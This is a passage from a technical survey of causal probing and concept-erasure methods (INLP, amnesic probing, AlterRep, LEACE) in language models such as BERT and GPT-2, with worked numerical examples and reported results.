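Suppose a model represents each noun with two numbers, and we have two plural and two singular nouns:

| Noun | Original h | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Plural | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Singular | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
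| Singular | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) | (0, 0) |

The first probe finds the direction (1, 0), which separates the classes perfectly, and the first round removes it. A probe can still classify three of the four nouns correctly by labeling a noun plural if its second number is above −2. The second round removes the direction (0, 1), and nothing is left. Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so INLP usually leaves some intact.

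INLP does not check whether the second coordinate encodes grammatical number or something that merely tends to accompany plurals. Researchers analysed this weakness formally in 2022. INLP also stops only linear probes from recovering the property. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of INLP to word vectors to remove the difference between words with male and female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network still reached 85 per cent.

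Several rounds may not be necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes mean projection, which removes only the direction between the averages of the two classes. In the table, the plural nouns average (1, 1) and the singular ones (−1, −1). Removing the direction between these points turns one noun of each class into (−1, 1) and the other into (1, −1), so no probe can distinguish the classes, but one of the two dimensions remains. On the gendered word vectors, one projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between words less.

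### Measuring what the model can no longer do

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether BERT relies on a property. They removed the property from BERT's representations, passed the results to the rest of the model and measured how much worse it predicted words.

In the example above, suppose the rest of the model computes 4x + y from the two numbers x and y, and chooses a plural verb if the result is positive. For the noun (1, 3), the result is 7 before removal and 3 after the first round, so the model still chooses the plural, but by a smaller margin. The first round would not affect a model that computes only y, even though a probe can read the noun's number perfectly from x. The second round removes y too, which leaves both models with no information about the noun. A large drop in performance after many rounds could therefore mean that the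 model used the property, or only that the removal destroyed too much information.

Elazar and colleagues added two checks. They compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. They also restored the property by attaching a vector for the correct label to each altered representation and retraining the last step of the model. If performance does not recover, INLP must have removed something else too.

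With the word itself visible in the input, BERT originally predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly. The removals, from 768 dimensions, had these effects:

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
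| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected phrase boundaries far better than guessing, which would be right about 59 per cent of the time, but removing the boundary information did not harm the model's performance. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered the model's accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions. Probe accuracy did not predict how much damage the removal did. That comparison covers only six properties. The number of directions removed also differs greatly between them, so Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance.

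Retraining the model with the 12 part-of-speech labels restored raised accuracy to 97.3 per cent, above its original level. Restoring the grammatical-relation labels raised it only to 73.8 per cent, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information. This check can miss unrelated damage, because the retrained model may use the labels to make up for it.

BERT originally predicted 57 per cent of hidden words correctly. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered this to 33 per cent, mostly by damaging predictions of grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 per cent, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 per cent. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Removing information about phrase boundaries now had a small effect of about one percentage point. For grammatical relations,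 INLP had erased every dimension, so it did exactly as much damage as random removal, and the test could not show whether BERT used those relations.

Later layers can also recover removed information. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than before. The later layers must have rebuilt the property from information that a linear probe could not detect.

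*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tests more precise ways to erase a property. In two of its three cases, removing random directions harmed the model more than INLP did, so INLP gave no evidence that the model used the property. This did not happen with mean projection or with LEACE, another way to erase linear information.

### Moving a representation across the boundary

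Erasing a property from a model's representations can show that the model depends on it, but not whether the model uses it correctly. If we erase information about where a clause ends, the model might make any kind of error. If we instead change the representation so that it encodes a word outside the clause as inside it, we can use grammar to predict which error should follow.

AlterRep makes changes of this kind. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, begin with the directions w that INLP finds, each of length one, and split a representation h into its components along them and a remainder r. They keep the remainder and give every component the sign they want:

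- h⁺ = r + α Σ |w · h| w
- h⁻ = r − α Σ |w · h| w

All the original probes classify h⁺ as having the property and h⁻ as lacking it, regardless of how they classified h. If α is 1, each component either keeps its value or moves to its mirror image across the boundary. Larger values of α move the component further from the boundary.

With only the first probe's direction, (1, 0), the plural noun (1, 3) in the two-dimensional example has the remainder (0, 3), and its singular counterfactual at α = 1 is (−1, 3). The model that computes 4x + y now gets −1 and switches to a singular verb, whereas erasing the direction had left its choice unchanged. At α = 4, the counterfactual is (−4, 3) and this model gets −13. The model that computes only y gets 3 in every case.

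Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep to study sentences such as "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy". The masked verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT treated the verb as part of the clause, it should predict a verb that agrees with "officers". So h⁺, which represents the verb as inside the clause, should make "are" more likely, and h⁻ should make "is" more likely.

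To find the directions, they trained probes to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They wanted the probes to detect clauses rather than particular words, so "book" appeared both in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", where it is not in a relative clause. They put all the verbs in the past tense because forms like "liked" are the same in the singular and the plural, which made the directions unlikely to encode the verb's number. They used eight directions and set α to 4.

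Probes detected the clauses with more than 90 per cent accuracy in every layer of BERT that takes context into account, but only interventions in layers 5 to 8 of 12 changed the verb probabilities as English grammar predicts. The effect was largest in layer 7, where h⁺ raised the average probability of the wrong verb by 14 percentage points, from about 8 per cent. BERT still usually preferred the right verb, so it must rely on more than the eight directions.

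The opposite change, h⁻, lowered the probability of an error by at most 2 points, because that probability was already low. Among sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, it lowered the probability by up to 16 points.

Several comparisons support the view that BERT uses clause boundaries. The intervention had no significant effect on sentences without a relative clause, or on sentences whose two nouns had the same number. Changes along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT's representation of clauses is partly general. In the larger version of BERT, the effect again appeared only in middle layers, 12 to 17 of 24.

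The lack of an effect in the other layers is weaker evidence because BERT's layers are nonlinear, and a later layer might extract clause boundaries in a way that these changes do not affect. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise more caution about negative results than about positive ones.

### Following a probe's gradient

AlterRep needs linear probes. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, developed a method that works with any probe that training by gradient descent can produce. Training normally adjusts the probe to fit the representation. Tucker and colleagues freeze the probe and adjust the representation, in small steps, to make the probe give the answer they want:

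h ← h − η ∇ₕ L(probe(h), desired answer),

where L is the probe's error, ∇ₕ L is the direction in which that error rises fastest and η is the size of the step.

If a probe treats the first number in the earlier noun (1, 3) as the log-odds that the noun is plural, the method with a step size of 1 moves the representation to (0.27, 3) and then to (−0.30, 3), where the probe's answer changes to "singular". The model that computes 4x + y still produces the plural there and switches only after the fourth step, at (−1.05, 3). With a linear probe, every step follows the same direction, so the result lies on the same line as AlterRep's, but with a nonlinear probe the path can curve.

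Tucker and colleagues tested the method on ambiguous sentences. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling", the verb is "were" if the woman saw them both, and "was" if the dog begins a new clause. The two readings have different syntax trees. One kind of probe predicted the distance between each pair of words in the tree, and another predicted each word's depth. Because both readings are valid, the intervention pushes the model towards one of them rather than towards a mistake.

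Using the distance probes to shift the representation towards the plural reading made plural verbs more likely, and three-layer probes worked better than linear ones. Changes made with the depth probes did not affect the verb consistently, although these probes had also recovered the trees accurately. The model's response to changes made with the complex probes is some evidence that they had found features it uses, whereas Hewitt and Liang's results favoured simple probes.

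In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, by contrast, changing the trees changed the answers only slightly and inconsistently. After the sentence "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", for example, the answer to "Who was desperate?" depends on whether "who were desperate" describes only the men. Probes read the trees accurately in this model too, and the interventions changed them as intended. The model may not use the information in the trees, although Tucker and colleagues note that they cannot prove this.

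Gradient methods are more flexible than AlterRep but harder to control. With AlterRep, a researcher can use α to set how far the representation moves, and knows that it moves only along the chosen directions. A gradient update may change any feature the probe responds to, including one that is only correlated with the property.

### Changing the sentence instead

All these interventions depend on a probe to locate the property, so they can also change something else. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) avoid this by editing the sentence and letting the model compute a new representation. Their program turns the Spanish sentence "El programador talentoso escribió el código" (the talented programmer wrote the code) into "La programadora talentosa escribió el código", where the programmer is a woman. It uses the sentence's grammatical structure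 to find the article and adjective that must change with the noun, and leaves "el código" unchanged.

The program works on ordinary text, whereas many earlier studies put different words into a few fixed templates. A native speaker judged only 73 of 100 edited sentences correct. Some correct edits are odd, such as one in which a man gives birth to six babies. Amini and colleagues keep such sentences because they separate grammatical gender from the contexts in which it usually occurs.

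The average difference between the representations of the two versions estimates the causal effect of gender. It pointed in much the same direction in two collections of Spanish text. The simpler difference between the average representations of masculine and feminine nouns in unedited text varied more between the collections, because it also reflects what people tend to write about men and women.

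Changing a noun's gender in a sentence affects every layer, so it cannot show which layer's information a model uses, as AlterRep did for relative clauses by editing representations. It can, however, test what a probe has learned. Amini and colleagues trained probes to predict the noun's gender from a single vector that summarises the whole sentence. The probes were more than 90 per cent accurate on ordinary sentences, but when the test also included the edited versions, accuracy fell to around 60 per cent, not far above chance. The probes had learned to infer gender largely from the rest of the sentence. New probes trained on both versions did considerably better, but still much worse than the original probes did on ordinary sentences.

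## 2022: Proof that probes use features correlated with the property

Relying on the rest of the sentence made the Spanish gender probes more accurate on ordinary text. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a probe may use such clues even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Methods that rely on the probe to remove the property then damage other features too. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of photographs where cows usually stand on grass. A probe for grass may respond to a cow's horns, and erasing what the probe has found would then also erase information about the cow.

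### A case that favours the probe

Kumar and colleagues call each number in h a feature, and they call a feature concept-causal if changing the property in the input would change it. If rewriting a man's biography as a woman's changes the third number in h but not the fourth, the third is concept-causal for gender and the fourth is counterfactually invariant to it, as Veitch and colleagues had defined that term a year earlier. For simplicity, Kumar and colleagues treat every feature that is not concept-causal as a task feature. A removal method succeeds if it erases the concept-causal features and leaves the task features intact.

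They then make the probe's job as easy as possible with two assumptions:

- The representation is disentangled, so h = (h_Y, h_C), where h_Y contains only task features and h_C only concept-causal ones.
- A linear boundary that uses h_C alone separates the two values of the property C without error.

Many boundaries may classify the training examples perfectly. A maximum-margin probe uses the one farthest from its nearest example, and this distance is called the margin. Under mild conditions, logistic regression approaches the same boundary if it trains long enough on data that a linear boundary can separate.

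The central lemma concerns the examples nearest to the best boundary that uses only h_C. If some linear function of the task features also separates these few examples by their value of C, the maximum-margin probe will put weight on the task features, even if they don't predict C for any other example and using them doesn't improve accuracy.

### Six surgeons and nurses

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the lemma with profession as the task and gender as the property. In the small version below, p is the profession feature, positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and g is the gender feature, positive for men and negative for women.

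| Person | (p, g) | After one INLP step |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (3, 1) | (1.44, −1.08) |
| Male surgeon | (1, 4) | (−1.28, 0.96) |
| Female surgeon | (1, −4) | (2.56, −1.92) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 4) | (−2.56, 1.92) |
| Female nurse | (−3, −1) | (−1.44, 1.08) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −4) | (1.28, −0.96) |

A gender probe that uses only g classifies everyone correctly with a margin of 1. The nearest people to its boundary are the male surgeon at (3, 1) and the female nurse at (−3, −1), whom p also separates. Tilting the probe's direction from (0, 1) to about (0.1, 0.995) increases their distance from the boundary to 1.3. The male nurse at (−1, 4) gets closer, but only from 4 to 3.9. The maximum-margin probe has direction w = (0.6, 0.8) and a margin of 2.6, so it relies heavily on profession to predict gender.

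The general proof works the same way. A small tilt towards the task features moves all the nearest examples away from the boundary. It may bring other examples closer, but they remain farther away than the nearest examples were before the tilt.

Adding a male nurse at (−3, 1) would prevent this. The nearest men would then include both a surgeon and a nurse, so any tilt would bring one of them closer to the boundary, and the best probe would use only g. Kumar and colleagues prove that when h_C is a single number, the probe uses task features only if they separate the nearest examples, so a few examples near the boundary can matter more than the overall correlation.

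An exception like this offers less protection in a representation with hundreds of dimensions. If the task features of the nearest examples are linearly independent, some linear function of those features separates the examples, whatever their labels. The lemma then applies even if the task and the property are unrelated in the data as a whole.

### A fair classifier becomes unfair

Suppose a classifier predicts "surgeon" whenever p is positive. It does not use gender and classifies all six people correctly, so removing gender should not affect it.

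For the male surgeon at (1, 4), w · h is 0.6 + 3.2 = 3.8, so INLP subtracts 3.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.28, 3.04) and leaves (−1.28, 0.96). His profession feature is now negative, so the model calls him a nurse. The female surgeon at (1, −4) started with the same profession feature, but INLP raises hers to 2.56, so the model still calls her a surgeon.

The new profession feature is 0.64p − 0.48g for everyone, so a classifier that uses it now depends on gender. The new gender feature also contains some of p. Kumar and colleagues prove that this mixing occurs whenever the probe puts weight on both kinds of feature, and that no later projection can undo it. Each projection sends many different points to the same place, so the original points can't be recovered. Even a new profession classifier trained on the projected points could get only five of the six right.

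Further steps do more damage. After the first step, another probe can still guess the gender of four of the six people, so INLP removes the only remaining direction, which leaves everyone at (0, 0). In general, each step shortens any representation that still has some length in the removed direction, so enough steps can reduce every representation to zero.

The theorem also covers a probe that uses only task features. The first projection would then damage those features and leave the property untouched. Kumar and colleagues call such a probe very unlikely, but their lemma rules it out under the theorem's assumptions, because h_C separates all the examples and adding some of h_C to the probe would widen its margin.

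### Adversarial removal

Another way to remove a property is to train the model against a probe. The probe learns to predict the property from the representation, while the model learns to perform its task and make the probe fail. Researchers hope the model will learn a representation that contains only task features.

An example with four people shows what can go wrong. The surgeons are a man at (p, g) = (1, 2) and a woman at (3, −2), and the nurses are a woman at (−1, −2) and a man at (−3, 2). The model must compress p and g into one number, and the profession classifier and the gender probe both divide people at zero. If the number is p, the classifier gets all four professions right with a margin of 1, but the probe gets only two of the four genders right.

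If the model instead uses 0.89p + 0.45g, both surgeons score 1.79 and both nurses score −1.79. The gender probe still classifies two people correctly, but the margin for profession is larger, so training favors this combination even though it includes the gender feature. Changing the male surgeon's gender feature from 2 to −2 would lower his score to zero, the boundary between the professions.

Kumar and colleagues prove that such an alternative exists when the task features identify every label correctly and the concept-causal features separate the examples nearest to the task boundary. The probe is equally accurate with either representation, so one cannot tell from its accuracy which one the model has learned. Under further assumptions about the nearest examples, they also prove that the ideal representation is not a stable solution of the joint training, because a small change that reintroduces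 gender improves the combined objective.

This result assumes more than the INLP result. The six people in the earlier table do not meet its conditions, because the surgeons nearest to the profession boundary are a man and a woman with opposite gender features. The best profession classifier for all six people uses only p.

### Tests on text

The team then tested both methods on text without imposing these assumptions. They used one artificial dataset and three real ones:

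| Dataset | Task | Property to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Does the text consist of number words? | Length |
| MNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race |

For each dataset, they varied κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the property agree. The two are uncorrelated at κ = 0.5.

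To test INLP, they first trained a classifier only on examples with one value of the property, such as MNLI pairs without negation words. They call this classifier clean because the property could not help it predict the label. They then froze the classifier and applied about 20 steps of INLP with probes trained at different values of κ. A successful removal method would have left the classifier's accuracy almost unchanged.

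On MNLI, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, at every value of κ except 0.5, where the labels are uncorrelated. On the two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60 per cent whenever the labels were correlated. On the synthetic text, it eventually reached 50 per cent at every value of κ, and fell faster when κ was higher. Since accuracy on the synthetic text fell even at κ = 0.5, correlation between the labels cannot be the only cause of the drop.

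Retraining the classifier after each step helped, but accuracy on the synthetic text, MNLI and Twitter-AAE still fell by more than 20 percentage points when κ was above 0.8.

Researchers who use INLP can stop when the task classifier starts to get worse, but the team found that this can leave the classifier more dependent on the property than before. They measured this dependence on synthetic text by lengthening or shortening an input and recording the change in the predicted probability. With κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped at the seventh step, and by then a change in length moved the probability by about 25 percentage points. With retraining, accuracy first dropped at the ninth step, and the probability moved by about 10 points.

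The probes' accuracy was also misleading. On representations from a clean classifier, a probe for the property scored about 50 per cent at κ = 0.5, as it should if the property is absent. Its accuracy rose with κ because the task features predicted the property better. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the model encoded negation or length.

Adversarial removal reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation in MNLI, and it made no significant difference on the Twitter datasets. None of the tested strengths of adversarial training removed the property completely. Adversarial training also made clean classifiers for MNLI and the synthetic text start using the property. For the synthetic text, more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced this reliance.

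On MNLI the probe's accuracy under adversarial training stopped falling at about κ. It would also stop there if removal had succeeded, because the remaining task features still agree with the property in a fraction κ of cases. Kumar and colleagues consider it a mistake to treat any remaining probe accuracy as proof that adversarial removal failed, as some earlier researchers had.

### The spuriousness score

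It is rarely possible to change a property in real text as cleanly as the length of a synthetic one. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose a score based on the minority group, the examples in which the task label and the property do not match in the usual way. In MNLI these are contradictions without a negation word and other pairs with one. A classifier f has the spuriousness score

ψ(f) = |1 − A(f) / A(clean)|,

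where A is accuracy on the minority group. If a clean classifier gets 80 per cent of these examples right and f gets 60 per cent, the score is 0.25. They define a similar score for probes, with the task label and the property exchanged.

On noisy versions of the synthetic text, the score correlated strongly with the direct measure based on changing the input (0.83 and 0.95), but each correlation was calculated from only a handful of settings.

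Damage can raise the score even when the classifier does not rely on the property. A classifier that guessed at random would get 50 per cent of the minority group right and score 0.375 in the example above, without using any features. The score can also miss the failure that the theorem describes. Among the six surgeons and nurses, the minority group is the female surgeon and the male nurse, and the classifier still gets both right after the first projection. Its mistakes are all in the majority group, so its score is zero even though it has begun to use gender. The direct measure on synthetic text does not have this problem, so it is stronger evidence that stopping INLP early can increase reliance on a property.

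### What a drop in accuracy no longer shows

Using the property would not have helped the clean classifiers in the INLP experiments, but INLP still lowered their performance. Kumar and colleagues conclude that someone using amnesic probing would wrongly take this drop as evidence that the classifiers had used the property.

The two checks that Elazar and colleagues added would not necessarily catch the error. One compares the damage from the targeted removal with the damage from removing random directions. In a space with 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the profession feature, so removing it would do almost no harm, and the targeted removal would look important by comparison.

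The other check restores the property's labels and retrains the last step of the model. After one projection of the six people, a retrained classifier given each person's gender can classify men as surgeons if their new profession feature is above −1.9, and women if it is above 1.9. The original classifier never used gender, but restoring it raises accuracy from four out of six to six out of six, which makes it look as if the model had lost accuracy because gender was removed.

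This objection is weaker when removing a property has no effect. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about phrase boundaries from BERT's representations, its predictions of visible words did not get worse. If the probes also removed features that tend to accompany phrase boundaries, BERT did not need those features for these predictions either.

The size and layer of an effect can also depend on the removal method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* reports that removing 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy from 94 per cent to 73 with INLP, 87 with mean projection and 90 with LEACE. *LEACE* (2023) found that 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left parts of speech detectable. INLP had its greatest effect when applied at layer 6, but LEACE's results suggest that the model uses parts of speech mainly at layer 11.

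AlterRep takes its directions from INLP's probes and so faces the same problem, although later researchers argue that counterfactual interventions fare better than removal.

### How much depends on the assumptions

If a probe's direction has a component along both p and g, subtracting the projection mixes them, however the probe was trained. The lemma's more surprising claim, that a probe will use task features even when they don't improve its accuracy, depends on the probe maximising its margin and on the data being perfectly separable. When a property's own features are not sufficient to predict it, a probe may use correlated ones simply because they improve its accuracy.

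The lemma proves that the weight on task features is not zero, but not how large it is. A very small weight would do little harm in one step, so experiments are needed to show that the damage can be serious. On the real datasets, however, each probe made only one pass through its training examples before INLP removed its direction, so it may have been far from the maximum-margin solution. If the probes had been trained for longer, INLP might have removed less of the task information.

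Whether INLP destroys everything depends on how long it runs and what else the representation contains. On the real datasets, the representations became shorter but did not shrink to zero, contrary to the team's expectations. They suggest that INLP left the rest because it consisted of features unrelated to the property.

In a comment on the online post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, Ravfogel, INLP's first author, agreed that INLP relies on correlation and can find a subspace substantially different from the true one, but maintained that such methods are "effective in practice". Later evidence suggests that the problem also occurs outside specially constructed cases. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compared linear probes for a concept with others trained to detect features that accompany the concept but are not necessary for it. The concept probes often relied heavily on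 such features while achieving high accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues blame the use of a probe as a stand-in for the property, and they expect other probe-based methods to fail similarly. But replacing the probe does not solve the problem. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, explain that a linear method can hide a property from every linear classifier only if it removes all covariance between the representation and the property. Among the six people, the average man is at (1, 3) and the average woman at (−1, −3), so any such method must erase the direction (1, 3). What remains is proportional to 3p − g, which is −1 for the male surgeon at (1, 4) and 7 for the female surgeon with the same profession feature.

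## 2023–2025: Separating a property's subspace from the rest of the representation

If gender and profession are correlated, a researcher who finds traces of gender in an edited representation can't tell whether the edit failed or the traces come from profession alone. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023, revised in 2025), Guerner and colleagues propose a measure of information that distinguishes the two cases.

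They build on the linear subspace hypothesis, which they trace to a 2016 paper by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues. Under this hypothesis, a language model encodes all its information about a concept, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, in one linear subspace of its representation space. A projection matrix P can then split every representation into two parts, h = h_C + h_R, where h_C = h − Ph lies in the concept subspace and h_R = Ph is the rest.

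### Erasing a property with one formula

To find candidate subspaces, Guerner and colleagues used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which needs only averages and covariances instead of a series of probes. It removes the covariance between the representation and the property, which is zero exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the property. *LEACE* proves that no linear predictor can then do better than a constant guess under convex measures of error, such as the one logistic regression minimises. With such a measure, a linear predictor's average error on a class is at least its error at the class's average representation. If all classes have the same average, giving every input the predictor's output at that average therefore does at least as well.

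The method has three steps:

1. Rescale the representations so that they vary equally in all directions and their entries are uncorrelated.
2. Project them onto the directions that are correlated with the property.
3. Undo the rescaling and subtract the result from the original representations.

For a property with two values, this amounts to

r(h) = h − σ · [σᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [σᵀΣ⁻¹σ],

where μ is the average representation, Σ is the covariance matrix of h and σ is the covariance of h with the property. LEACE therefore removes a single direction, σ.

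For the six surgeons and nurses with profession feature p and gender feature g, σ is (1, 3). LEACE maps each person to (3p − g) · (0.26, −0.21), while an orthogonal projection gives (3p − g) · (0.3, −0.1). Both leave men and women with the same average. The orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on one particular line, but LEACE can use a different line, which reduces the average squared change from 10.87 to 10.35.

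Smaller edits do less unrelated damage. Using LEACE to erase parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size had no effect. An older linear method, which does not correct for correlations between features, raised the error to 3.24 bits, so a researcher who relied on it would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

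*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) stresses that men and women can have equal averages overall but different averages within each profession. After erasure, 3p − g averages zero for both men and women. Among surgeons, however, it averages 3.5 for men and 7 for women, and among nurses −7 for men and −3.5 for women. A linear predictor that compares people in the same profession can still use gender. This may help explain a result from the LEACE experiments on real biographies, which measured the typical gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession. Erasing gender from BERT's representations reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised it to 0.158.

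### When the right subspace looks wrong

Guerner and colleagues give an example in which even a perfect split appears to fail. Suppose a language model produces only two verbs, "goes" 70 per cent of the time and "walk" 30 per cent. One component of its representation, h_C, encodes number, and the other, h_R, encodes the lemma, the verb's dictionary form. The lemma "go" always comes with the singular and "walk" with the plural, so anyone who knows the lemma also knows the number. The mutual information between h_R and number is

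−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits,

which is all the information about number there is. By this measure, removing h_C has achieved nothing.

The measure also does not distinguish the right subspace from the wrong one. If a researcher removed the lemma by mistake, the remaining component would carry the same 0.88 bits. An eraser would have to remove both components to bring the figure to zero.

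Guerner and colleagues instead ask what the model would produce if the two components were independent. They pair each h_R with values of h_C drawn from all contexts, including those with other lemmas:

| Verb | Original frequency | After recombination |
|---|---|---|
| goes | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% |
| go | 0% | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% |
| walks | 0% | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% |
| walk | 30% | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |

The verb is now singular 70 per cent of the time with either lemma, so h_R carries zero bits about number. If the researcher had mistaken the lemma component for the concept subspace, the remaining component would determine the verb's number after recombination, so the measure would still be 0.88 bits.

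In general, for a next word W, they compute

q(W | h_R) = Σ p(W | h_R + h_C) p(h_C),

where the sum runs over the possible values of h_C and p(W | h) is the model's own prediction. They use the same recombination to find what h_C contributes. Mutual information under this distribution, written I_q below, is counterfactual because it depends on what the model would do with combinations that its training text may never have produced.

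### Four requirements for a concept subspace

A good split should put all the information about the property in one part and everything else in the other. Guerner and colleagues state this as four requirements, each of which a split meets if the quantity is below some small number ε:

- **Erasure:** I_q(C; h_R) is small, so the rest of the representation does not determine the property.
- **Encapsulation:** I_q(C; h) − I_q(C; h_C) is small, so the concept subspace contains everything the representation encodes about the property.
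- **Containment:** I_q(W; h_C | C) is small, so once the property is known, the concept subspace gives no further information about the next word.
- **Stability:** I_q(W; h | C) − I_q(W; h_R | C) is small, so the rest of the representation keeps all the other information about the next word.

Deleting the whole representation would satisfy erasure but not stability. Using the whole representation as the concept subspace would satisfy encapsulation, but h_C would then also encode the lemma, which violates containment.

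To justify recombining the parts, the team proposes a causal graph for how a language model produces a word. The text makes some values of C more likely and also determines h_R. C governs h_C, and h_C and h_R together determine the next word's probabilities. The text therefore confounds C and h_R, which is why number and lemma can be correlated.

After an intervention that sets C to c, the probability of the next word is

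p(W | h_R, do(C = c)) = Σ p(W | h_R + g_C) p(g | c),

where g runs over the representations of other texts in which the property has the value c, and g_C is the part of g in the concept subspace. To make a verb plural, for example, a researcher keeps h_R from the current sentence and averages the model's predictions over number components taken from plural contexts.

Guerner and colleagues prove that if the graph is correct, all four requirements hold exactly. Good scores are therefore evidence for the graph but do not prove it. The team acknowledges that the graph departs from reality, because in an actual Transformer the text determines h completely and leaves no separate role for C.

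### Number, gender and restaurant reviews

The team tested verb number in GPT-2 large and Llama 2, the gender of adjectives in a French version of GPT-2, and opinions about four aspects of restaurants. For the restaurant reviews, they added a prompt such as "The food was" and classified possible next words as positive or negative. They converted the four quantities into ratios for which 1 is ideal:

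| Property and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Ambiance, GPT-2 large | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Food, GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Mean of all cases | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

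In GPT-2 large, LEACE removed most of the information about grammatical number and left the other information almost intact. But the direction it removed contains only about half of the information about number by itself. Stability is a ratio that compares recombined representations with natural ones, so it can exceed 1.

A high erasure score is not enough to show that a method has isolated a property. LEACE scored 0.84 for erasing ambiance, but the direction it erased contained only 9 per cent of the information about ambiance. The two parts together accounted for a quarter of that information, and the rest disappeared when the researchers recombined the parts, so LEACE had not isolated ambiance in one of them.

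The erasure score for food in GPT-2 large was 0.74, but would have been 0.27 with ordinary mutual information. Guerner and colleagues conclude that much of the information left after erasure was only correlated with food, and that LEACE had found the direction for food more accurately than the lower score implies.

They also used the subspaces to control which word form the models preferred. In both English models, setting the number produced the intended verb form almost as often as the unedited models chose the correct one. This worked even though the number direction held only about half the information, so control does not require a complete concept subspace. The intervention failed for French gender. Erasure had not greatly reduced the French model's accuracy, and the intervention produced the intended gender even less often than the model chose the correct one after erasure. The team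 attributes the failure to the French model, which is smaller and was trained on less data, and notes that small English versions of GPT-2 also did badly.

A final test used CEBaB, a benchmark that Abraham and colleagues published in 2022. It pairs restaurant reviews with versions in which people changed only the opinion about one aspect, such as the service. The change in a sentiment classifier's prediction between the two versions shows the actual effect of that aspect. A method that edits representations has to predict this effect without seeing the second version.

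With BERT and five-star ratings, adding the intervention to LEACE reduced the error in the direction of the predicted effect from 0.77 to 0.58, where 0 means the right direction and 1 an unrelated one. Adding it to INLP reduced the error from 0.60 to 0.54, below the 0.63 of the best earlier method on the benchmark. With GPT-2, however, the errors stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, so the predicted direction was almost unrelated to the right one, while the best earlier method scored 0.59. Intervening on C is therefore often better than erasing it, but it does not reliably predict the effect of editing a text.

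The low encapsulation scores have at least two possible explanations. LEACE uses correlations in natural data, so the direction it found may mix the property with something else. Alternatively, the models may encode part of the property nonlinearly, in which case no linear subspace would contain all of it. Choosing P to optimise the counterfactual measure could help decide between them, but Guerner and colleagues found this impractical because it requires nested sums over every possible representation.

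### Defining a property by pairs of words

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) address correlated features by using counterfactual pairs of words to define a property's direction, instead of measuring what an eraser leaves behind. The pairs for gender include "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen". Veitch had also led the 2021 work that defined counterfactual invariance.

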